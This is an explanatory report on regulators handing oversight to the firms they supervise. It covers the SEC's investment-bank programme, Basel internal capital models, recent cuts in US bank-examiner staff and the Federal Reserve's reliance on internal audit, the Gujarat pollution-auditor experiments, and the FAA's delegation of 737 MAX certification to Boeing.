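Before the 2004 rule, broker-dealers had to pass one of two tests, only one of which limited debt to 15 times capital. Critics often say the rule abolished this limit, but firms that used the other test were not subject to it.

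#### Why the programme closed

By September 21, 2008, the SEC had no investment banks left to supervise in this way. Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. A few days later, Cox (2008) confirmed in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* that the programme was ending and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the banks' freedom to leave at any time had weakened the SEC's authority over those that stayed.

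Legal powers are part of regulatory capacity, so this explanation fits a broad version of the critics' argument, though not one about budgets. It also suited Cox because it shifted blame from his agency to Congress, but the law had not stopped the SEC from finishing its inspections before it approved the banks.

Compulsory supervision had not prevented similar failures among banks and thrifts. IndyMac and 11 others had already failed in 2008 when the SEC chairman told senators, in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (Cox, 2008), that the SEC had borrowed its capital and liquidity measures from commercial banking, with similarly unfortunate results. Neither the banks and thrifts nor the firms the SEC supervised had risk models that allowed for a collapse of the whole mortgage market.

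### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

The SEC had borrowed its capital method from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards. The committee's first accord, Basel I, gave each type of loan a fixed risk weight. A bank needed at least $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary company loans, whether the borrowers were strong or weak. Basel II, which the committee agreed in 2004, let banks estimate the risk themselves if their supervisor approved their models.

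For loans to companies, the calculation has this form:

required capital = loan × share lost in a default × (default rate in a very bad year − average default rate) × adjustment for the loan's length

The committee defines a very bad year as one so severe that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years. Its formula calculates the default rate in such a year from the bank's estimate of the average rate. The bank supplies only this estimate under the simpler version of Basel II, but under the advanced version it also estimates the share of a loan it would lose in a default.

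The table shows the capital required for $100 million of two-and-a-half-year loans to large companies, assuming the bank loses 45 percent of the money it lent to any company that defaults.

| Bank's estimate of the average yearly default rate | Default rate in a very bad year | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 19.0 percent | $9.2 million |
| 1 percent | 14.0 percent | $7.4 million |
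| 0.5 percent | 9.8 percent | $5.6 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of borrowers' probability of default from 1 percent to 0.5 percent needs about a quarter less capital for the same loans. If the borrowers are that safe, this is what the Basel Committee intended, because fixed weights required the same capital for loans to safe and risky companies. But shareholders usually prefer the bank to hold less capital, so the bank also gains if the estimate is too low.

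Supervisors can compare a bank's estimated default rates with later defaults, but this takes time. A bank with 1,000 borrowers would expect five defaults a year at a rate of 0.5 percent and ten at 1 percent. If eight borrowers defaulted, either estimate could be right. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so several years with few defaults provide little evidence of whether a model works.

#### German estimates and actual defaults

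*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares German banks' estimates with what happened to their loans. The banks began using the new approach in 2007. Supervisors had to approve each model, so banks moved their loans over in stages, and for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. This let the researchers compare the two groups within the same bank.

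An earlier version of the study found that the default rates banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans under the model-based approach required less capital than loans under fixed weights, but they defaulted more often and lost more money. In the table above, a bank that estimated a default rate of 1 percent when the true rate was 2 percent would hold a fifth less capital than it should.

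Honest mistakes could explain part of this, since the period included the financial crisis and defaults were unusually high. Two other results suggest that banks knew more than they reported. Banks charged higher interest on the loans they made under their models, as a lender would for a riskier borrower. Banks that stood to save more capital also underreported risk by more.

The large banks that adopted models increased their lending at the expense of smaller banks that kept fixed weights. The reform therefore also rewarded firms that could afford to build models.

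The Basel Committee adopted internal models to match capital more closely to risk, not because supervisors were short of staff. The German results are still relevant to the critics' argument because they show how a firm may handle a delegated task when its regulator can't easily detect a wrong answer.

After the financial crisis, American regulators made the largest banks calculate their capital requirements twice, once with their own models and once with the regulators' standard formula, and meet the higher result. This limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate. In March 2026 the regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026).

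### Fewer examiners in 2025 and 2026

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. All three have been cutting staff.

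The FDIC's staff fell by about 20 percent in 2025, from more than 6,300 to just over 5,000, through buyouts, early retirements and other departures. According to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*, the agency's inspector general warned that the losses could strain its ability to examine banks and handle failures. The division that deals with failed banks lost 22 percent of its staff, and 28 percent of those who remained could retire in 2026.

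The agency also planned fewer targeted reviews and fewer examiners for banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, and less frequent consumer compliance examinations at many smaller banks. Travis Hill, then its acting chairman, defended the plan at a board meeting in December 2025, saying the FDIC had found places to cut "without sacrificing our ability to fulfill our core responsibilities" (Bloomberg Law, *FDIC Workforce Cuts Won't Detract From Agency Mission, Hill Says*, 2025). The 2026 plan had 1,300 fewer employees than were authorised for 2025, including nearly 330 fewer examiners. Most of these reductions are probably the departures already described, so the two totals should not be added.

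The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision and regulation division from an authorised 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed to trim bank supervision staff by 30%* (2025), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. That division works for the Board of Governors in Washington, but the 12 regional Reserve Banks employ the teams that examine banks, so the plan did not mean a 30 percent cut in examiners.

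Less is known about the OCC. In June 2026 it offered new buyouts to limit the need for layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026).

### The Federal Reserve's instruction on internal audit

When examiners order a bank to correct a serious problem, they issue a finding, formally called a "matter requiring attention" or, if the problem is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Once the bank believes it has fixed the problem, somebody has to confirm the fix. This step, called validation, may involve reading new procedures, testing computer systems or going through loan files.

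In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo dated October 29, 2025, Aiken and Williams (2025) told Federal Reserve examiners not to repeat validation work if a bank's internal audit department was in good standing. The Federal Reserve published the memo in November. On April 21, 2026, Guynn and Williams (2026) replaced it with a longer version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. The two versions differ in several ways that matter to a bank with an open finding.

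| | November 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When examiners may do their own validation | Only if they have rated internal audit unsatisfactory | If they judge internal audit ineffective or unsatisfactory, if the bank has none, or if its auditors have not validated the repair |
| What they do otherwise | Rely on internal audit | Assess the auditors' validation, and rely on it if it is satisfactory |
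| Whether the repair lasts | Close the finding without waiting to see, then monitor the bank | Close the finding without testing for this, and issue a new one if the repair fails |
| Problems the bank reports itself | No special treatment | Usually a nonbinding observation instead of a finding, if the bank promptly starts a reasonable repair |

The April version is stricter about the auditors' work. Under the November wording, a good rating for the whole department was enough, but examiners must now judge the particular piece of work. The April version does less to ensure that fixes last, because it drops the instruction to monitor the bank after closing a finding. Examiners might still notice if the problem returns, but they no longer have a specific duty to check.

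Guynn and Williams also raised the standard for issuing a finding about a bank's safety. Before issuing one, examiners must conclude in good faith that the problem creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or has already done significant harm. They can raise lesser problems as observations, which do not bind the bank. If examiners depart from the new principles, banks can report them to senior supervisors.

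#### From finding to closure

The next table shows the steps for handling a problem at a large bank under both systems. The older steps come mainly from an evaluation by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026).

| Step | Before October 2025 | Under the April 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners discover a problem | They can issue a finding for weak procedures or records | They issue a finding for a breach of the law or a threat of significant harm, and an observation for lesser problems |
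| The bank responds | It sends a plan and carries out the repair | The same |
| The bank submits its evidence | The evidence may include its auditors' validation | The auditors' validation becomes the main evidence |
| Examiners check the repair | They do their own tests, or rely on internal audit if it is effective | They review the scope and quality of the auditors' work, and do their own tests only in the exceptional cases |
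| Examiners close the finding | They may wait to see whether the repair lasts | They close it as soon as the bank has fixed the problem |

Suppose a bank has been approving business loans without properly checking borrowers' income. Under the older system, an examiner might choose 50 recent loan files and check each one. Under the new system, the bank's auditors choose and check the files, and the examiner reads their report. The examiner could object if the auditors had looked at only five files, or had taken them all from the bank's best branch. But an examiner who never opens a file will not discover that an auditor passed one that should have failed.

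The change is smaller than critics sometimes suggest, because examiners were already allowed to rely on an effective internal audit department. They are now required to in most cases.

### The regulators' case

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that examiners had been spending their time on the wrong things. She told Congress that a review of every open finding had turned up many that concerned procedures or documents and did not threaten a bank's safety, and others that held small banks to the practices of the largest (*Statement by Michelle W. Bowman*, 2026). She did not say how many findings fell into either group, and the Federal Reserve judged them by its own new standard.

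Bowman has a stronger example in the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank. In her July 2026 speech *Modernizing financial regulation*, she pointed out that the bank had dozens of open findings when it failed, and concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The findings didn't save the bank, but their number could also mean that examiners had seen some of its problems and had not forced it to solve them quickly enough, as with the SEC and Bear Stearns. According to the Federal Reserve's own 2023 review, those problems included weaknesses in the bank's internal audit.

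The inspector general's July 2026 report supports the complaint about delay. The evaluators looked at 15 findings at 13 large banks. Six came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners compare many banks on the same subject. Examiners took several months to close five of these six after the bank had sent in its evidence. The sample was small and not random, but staff told the evaluators that such delays were common.

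Delay is a safety risk as well as a frustration for banks, because a problem can get worse if a repair has not worked and nobody checks it for months.

However, the evidence for the particular remedy is weaker. The Federal Reserve OIG attributed the delays mainly to examiners waiting for the next annual horizontal review, and staff also blamed the layers of approval needed to close a finding. Examiners had closed three of the nine findings that came from work at individual banks, and the evaluators saw no pattern of delay in those three. The Federal Reserve could have ended much of the waiting by letting examiners finish their tests as soon as the evidence arrived.

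### Did the staff cuts cause the change?

The order of events at the Federal Reserve does not fit the critics' argument well. Supervision staff learned of Bowman's new priorities on August 6, 2025. The first memo on internal audit followed on October 29, and the press reported the planned 30 percent staff cut the next day. Most of the cut was still to come, so a shortage of staff cannot easily explain the memo.

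Officials did not cite a shortage either. They said they wanted to remove duplication and concentrate on material financial risk. They also had little need to save the government money, because the Federal Reserve funds itself from its earnings and banks fund the other two agencies through fees and insurance premiums.

The differences between the agencies are also evidence against a simple link between staff cuts and the transfer of oversight to banks. The FDIC has the largest documented loss of staff, and its announced response was mostly to examine some banks less often or less closely. The formal instruction to rely on internal audit came from the Federal Reserve. *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*, a May 2026 Reuters summary in the Miami Herald, reports that all three agencies had narrowed their attention to material financial risks, but it attributes the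 instruction on internal audit only to the Federal Reserve.

A shared belief that supervision had become excessive explains the sequence better. Bowman was responsible for both the new principles and the staff reduction. The policy may also have led to the cut, since an agency that does less testing needs fewer people.

The staff losses could still force supervisors to keep relying on banks' own checks, because a later vice chair who wanted examiners to test repairs again might not have enough people who knew how.

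### Who judges the auditors

Internal auditors know the bank's systems, work there all year, and report to its board of directors instead of the managers whose work they check. But the bank employs them, and a critical report can delay a project or cost a colleague a bonus. Risk professionals and regulators fear that business units will put more pressure on audit teams as supervisors withdraw, according to Risk.net's *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*. The units have more reason to apply pressure because an auditor's approval now does more to close a finding. Nobody has yet measured whether the pressure has increased.

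The safeguard is the examiner who judges the bank's audit department. An official told the Federal Reserve's inspector general that the Federal Reserve aims to review each audit department roughly once every three years, so a department could lose its best people soon after a good review and keep its rating for more than two years. The April instruction to assess each validation reduces this risk, but examiners can see only what the auditors chose to write down. The inspector general suggested more frequent reviews, and the Federal Reserve was considering whether to change its guidance.

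Examiners also need skill to judge an audit, and they may lose it if they only read auditors' reports. Critics describe this gradual loss of expertise, but it would take years to appear, and the new principles are only a year old.

The Federal Reserve relies on other agencies too. Guynn and Williams told staff to use the FDIC's or the OCC's examinations "to the fullest extent possible" when that agency is the main supervisor of an insured bank inside a holding company. The policy avoids duplicating examinations and follows a 1999 law. But the FDIC has lost a fifth of its staff and the OCC is reducing its own, so the Federal Reserve is relying more on agencies that have fewer people.

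The Federal Reserve is also reorganising bank supervision into five regions, each under a single leader, and plans to raise the size at which a bank faces tougher standards, Berry (2026) reported in October in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

Official figures will not easily show whether the new approach is working, because they can improve when examiners grade more leniently, even if banks are no safer. The three groups of large institutions had a total of 457 open findings at the end of 2025. That number has probably fallen since, because examiners have been closing or downgrading findings that do not meet the new standard. The share of large banks that the Federal Reserve rated "well-managed" rose in January 2026, when it changed its definition.

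Banks look healthy, but reported capital can miss serious problems. More than 99 percent of banks were well capitalised at the end of 2025, and borrowers were behind on 1.6 percent of loans, about half the long-run average. However, Bear Stearns also met its capital requirement until the week it collapsed, and the unsupervised thrifts of the 1980s reported improving capital while their real position worsened.

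The Federal Reserve could get better evidence by testing a random sample of the repairs that internal auditors have approved. If examiners retested 100 repairs and found that three had failed, the Fed would have good grounds to trust the auditors, while 30 failures would be a reason to change the policy. Some repairs would also need a second test a year later, because a bank can follow a new procedure for a month and then abandon it. The April principles rule out most such tests, so Guynn or a successor would have to make an exception. The inspector general's office has said it may review how the reliance on internal audit works in practice.

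## Field experiments, 2009 to 2018: who pays the inspector, and what more inspections achieve

In 2009, pollution regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat began retesting a random sample of private auditors' work. They also changed who chose those auditors and how the auditors earned their fees. Economists assigned factories by lottery to either the new system or the old one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, and that the dirtiest factories then polluted less.

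### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversaw about 20,000 plants. It had too few staff to inspect them all, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In 1995 farmers took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, in addition to the board's inspections. Private checking grew because public checking had fallen short, as critics of weak regulators would expect, but a court ordered the audits and the board kept its powers.

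Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

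But plants chose their auditors and bargained over the price. The plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that the travel, sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about $800. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports so unreliable that its staff gave them little more than a formal review.

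### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 plants used the new system and 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat fee of about $900 in the first year |
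| Who repeated the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, which retested a random 20 percent of readings without warning |
| What the auditor earned for accuracy | Nothing extra | In the second year, about $1,050 an audit for the most accurate half of auditors, and $700 or $800 for the others |

The changes were meant to reinforce each other. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work, or return part of it to the plant. Repeat measurements would achieve less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work.

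### More honest reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke), but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

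Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal under the old system and about 5 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system. These firms' behavior also counts against a view Duflo and colleagues attribute to earlier researchers, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

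About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. The average reading at those plants was 191, against a legal limit of 30, so a plant could make a large cut and still break the law.

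The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The board's penalties probably explain this, since only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. Closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's power made up under 10 percent of the board's responses when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70 percent when its reading was above ten times the limit.

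The average fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings reduces the estimate by a third to a half. The researchers thought these readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper found no clear change in air pollution alone.

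The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system and not at the others, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

### Harder things to audit

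A college could repeat a chimney reading with the same equipment about ten days later, but the FAA would need another engineer who understood the system, and probably far more time, to repeat a Boeing engineer's finding on flight-control software. Random assignment also requires plenty of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations other than manufacturers could judge the design of a new airliner. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in fields where they need a long time to learn a client's business, such as financial accounting.

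Repeating a random sample of the work should be easier to apply elsewhere, because the regulator needs experts for only a fraction of the checks. In Gujarat, the colleges retested 20 percent of readings, whereas the 2015 audit of aircraft companies found that the FAA had reviewed the work of only about 4 percent of approvers at suppliers' plants. Sampling still requires people who can do the original job, and Gujarat's board found them in colleges that had no commercial relationship with the plants.

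Evidence from other industries also suggests that who pays matters. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did, much as Nestlé's own auditors found problems that Peanut Corporation's auditor missed. Auditors in the study also reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, or had audited the same factory before. The audits weren't randomly assigned, so differences between the factories could explain some of these results.

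The last result complicates the advice on long assignments, because an auditor who returns each year understands the factory better but may also become friendlier with its managers. American policymakers faced the same choice after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform law did not require it.

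Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison from a more complex industry, credit rating. Two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Firms' promises to check themselves also seem to depend on public inspectors. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that had committed to self-regulation under the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. If this holds elsewhere, firms will have less reason to do checks well when an agency hands them over because it has lost inspectors.

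### India adopts part of the design

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random and setting fixed fees across the state in 2015, after the High Court approved the changes. Plants still pay for their audits, but software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor a board official can. Industry money can therefore fund independent checks as long as firms don't choose who does them.

The board had also approved repeat measurements by outside experts, but 3ie found that it still had not started them four years later. Officials instead reviewed the audit reports themselves. The reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or resistance from existing auditors. Without independent measurements, the board can't easily tell whether auditors have stayed honest since the experiment. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the system but continued to let plants certify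 their own compliance.

In August 2025 India's government adopted national rules for private environmental auditors. State pollution boards had 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), and the government wanted auditors to help "bridge the manpower and infrastructure deficits". The shortage came before the transfer, and officials gave it as the reason, so the case passes two of the tests in the opening section. More money might not have filled the posts quickly, because the government also blamed slow recruitment approvals and a lack of suitable applicants.

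Mongabay India also describes research from the heavily polluted Indo-Gangetic Plain, where factories hired auditors to help them get permits because state boards lacked the capacity to inspect the factories themselves. Aircraft manufacturers have the same incentive to hire inspectors who will help them get approval.

The new rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), follow only part of the Gujarat design:

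- **Choice of auditor:** The rules require random assignment, but they also let plants commission audits themselves and don't explain how the two fit together.
- **Payment:** They leave the amount of the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines.
- **Conflicts of interest:** They bar auditors who have family or financial ties to a plant, or who would be checking their own earlier work.
- **Repeat measurements:** They tell a new agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include measuring pollution again.

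Bans on conflicts of interest are useful, but Gujarat's old system also had safeguards on paper, and its auditors still filed false reports. Under the national rules, audits are meant to supplement official inspections, and the government can at least still overrule auditors, because an official's report prevails over an auditor's if the two conflict.

Someone also has to act on honest reports. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the pollution board in the state of Bihar, told Mongabay India that boards need stronger enforcement powers as well as more staff. The boards often rely on other authorities to close a plant, although India's Supreme Court ruled in August 2025 that they can impose damages for environmental harm themselves.

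### Twice as many inspections

While the auditor experiment was running, the same economists tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report doubling the inspection rate at a group of plants chosen at random rather than by inspectors. Compliance rose only slightly.

Inspectors were already concentrating on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Inspectors found fewer extreme violations on the extra random visits than on the visits they chose themselves, and the board punished extreme violations most severely.

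Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit to a plant chosen by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a visit to a random plant. This estimate comes from a model of how the regulator chose plants, fitted to the experiment's results, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

The experiment shows why headcount alone is a poor measure of regulatory capacity. If good targeting depends on experience, an agency that replaces veterans with the same number of trainees could become much less effective, though the study didn't compare experienced inspectors with new ones. It also doesn't show that cuts are harmless, because a cut could remove well-targeted visits as well as less useful ones.

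Even experienced inspectors had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Honest private audits could make public inspectors more effective, without replacing them, by showing them which plants to visit.

Targeting may be harder in technical industries. Gujarat's inspectors could learn from repeated visits which plants were dirty. But the FAA certifies a new airliner only occasionally, and a design can have a serious flaw that shows no early signs. Risk-based inspection therefore seems better suited to food plants with years of test results than to a new kind of flight-control system.

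Penalties can matter more than extra visits. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American water pollution and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. This makes it more plausible that OSHA's few very large fines in the 1980s influenced employers who never received one. But American plants must regularly report their own discharges, so regulators can often find water violations without a visit, which is not true of most workplace hazards.

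### Random safety inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency selected some employers in hazardous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible ones that were not selected. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by about 9 percent relative to the others, and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26 percent.

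The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, or put firms out of business. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that workplace inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That estimate is an extrapolation from 409 workplaces in one state, so it is much less certain than the fall in injuries.

Random visits seem to have worked better in California than in Gujarat, perhaps because many of the Gujarat plants already saw inspectors regularly. In the auditor experiment, Gujarat's board had inspected nearly four-fifths of plants in the previous year. A third visit in the same year may reveal little beyond any easily fixed hazards found on the first. The board also rarely imposed severe penalties for moderate violations. Neither study tested these explanations, and preventing injuries differs from controlling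 pollution in many other ways.

A later trial by the same three researchers looked at federal inspections. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes an OSHA programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) that an inspection under the programme reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over the next five years. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces better.

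Injuries are common enough for a study of 818 workplaces to detect a 9 percent change. Aviation and bank regulators could also assign extra checks at random, but disasters are too rare to measure the effect, so the regulators would have to judge the results by the errors that repeat checks find.

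## Boeing since the 737 MAX: authority taken back and returned

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The FAA had left certification of that software to Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit, made up of company employees who make findings on the agency's behalf.

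Congressional investigators later collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. These records make it possible to weigh the FAA's staff shortage against other causes, including decisions by its own managers and information that Boeing withheld. Events since then have also tested whether the FAA can take work back from a manufacturer. In 2019 it took over issuing the final certificates for new 737 MAXs, and in July 2026 it finished returning that power to Boeing.

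### How the software worked

The 737 MAX updates a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous version's and sit in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

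MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle became too steep, the software automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could activate it in normal flight. It could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

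A Lion Air crew survived this fault the day before the first crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the others to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

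Many aviation safety experts have criticised Boeing for letting one sensor control the system. Some commentators blamed the airlines' maintenance or the pilots' inexperience. Poor maintenance may explain why Lion Air's sensor was faulty, but not why Boeing designed the system to rely on a single sensor, and three of the four pilots had spent more than 4,000 hours flying 737s.

### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

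Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737. Under the FAA's rules for changed products, a manufacturer must reassess the new parts and anything they affect, while the rest of the aircraft can keep its older approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that this process had been followed. But the process did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes would interact across the whole aircraft.

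Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. In March 2016 the company gave the software more power to move the stabilizer at low speed, to meet the FAA's requirements for how the aircraft behaves near a stall. The international reviewers described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

The table shows what people inside Boeing knew at each stage and how much of it reached the FAA, according to the House committee.

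| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
| 2013 | Employees worry that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, and a unit member accepts their plan to describe it as an addition to an existing system | Briefings that present MCAS as a modification of the existing system |
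| 2015 | A unit member asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Two senior managers of the MAX programme approve the more powerful version | FAA test pilots learn of it, but the office overseeing Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training do not |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a unit member questions whether pilots could cope with repeated activation, and Boeing makes minor adjustments | Nothing |
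| 2017 | Boeing knows that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAXs, but keeps delivering them | Nothing from the unit member who knew |

The simulator result mattered because Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to recognise and stop a malfunction, and FAA guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. At least four unit members knew how long Boeing's test pilot had taken to respond, but no rule required them to tell the FAA.

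Boeing also did not label MCAS a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. Hours after its managers approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful, the company asked the FAA's pilot-training group to let it leave the software out of the flight crew's manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign, and most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

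Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it said its employees had described the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines over many years, and had called it new. The international reviewers agreed that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But the information went to separate groups in fragments, which made its significance hard to recognise. The same review found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted for certification (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

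Unit members also had reasons to keep quiet. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, while it was certifying the MAX, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. Boeing had agreed in a 2015 settlement with the FAA that the two most senior people in its ODA would not advocate for the company.

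### How much Boeing certified, and who was watching

Four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data. This figure is one source of the claim, common after the crashes, that Boeing "self-certified" more than 90 percent of the MAX. But it covers all four companies in the year after the FAA approved the MAX, so it does not measure how much of the MAX's certification work Boeing approved.

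The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, or 32 percent. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The popular figure is therefore close to the final share, but it does not show this increase. The term "self-certified" is also legally wrong, as it is for any ODA unit, though the House committee found several cases in which Boeing's unit members failed to act as the FAA's representatives.

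The number of tasks delegated doesn't show how important they were. The international reviewers found that the FAA at first had its own staff handle the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated them to Boeing. The agency also let Boeing accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that its design meets the rules, and later handed over more. The reviewers did not see this as a common practice at other companies, although they had not studied those companies exhaustively.

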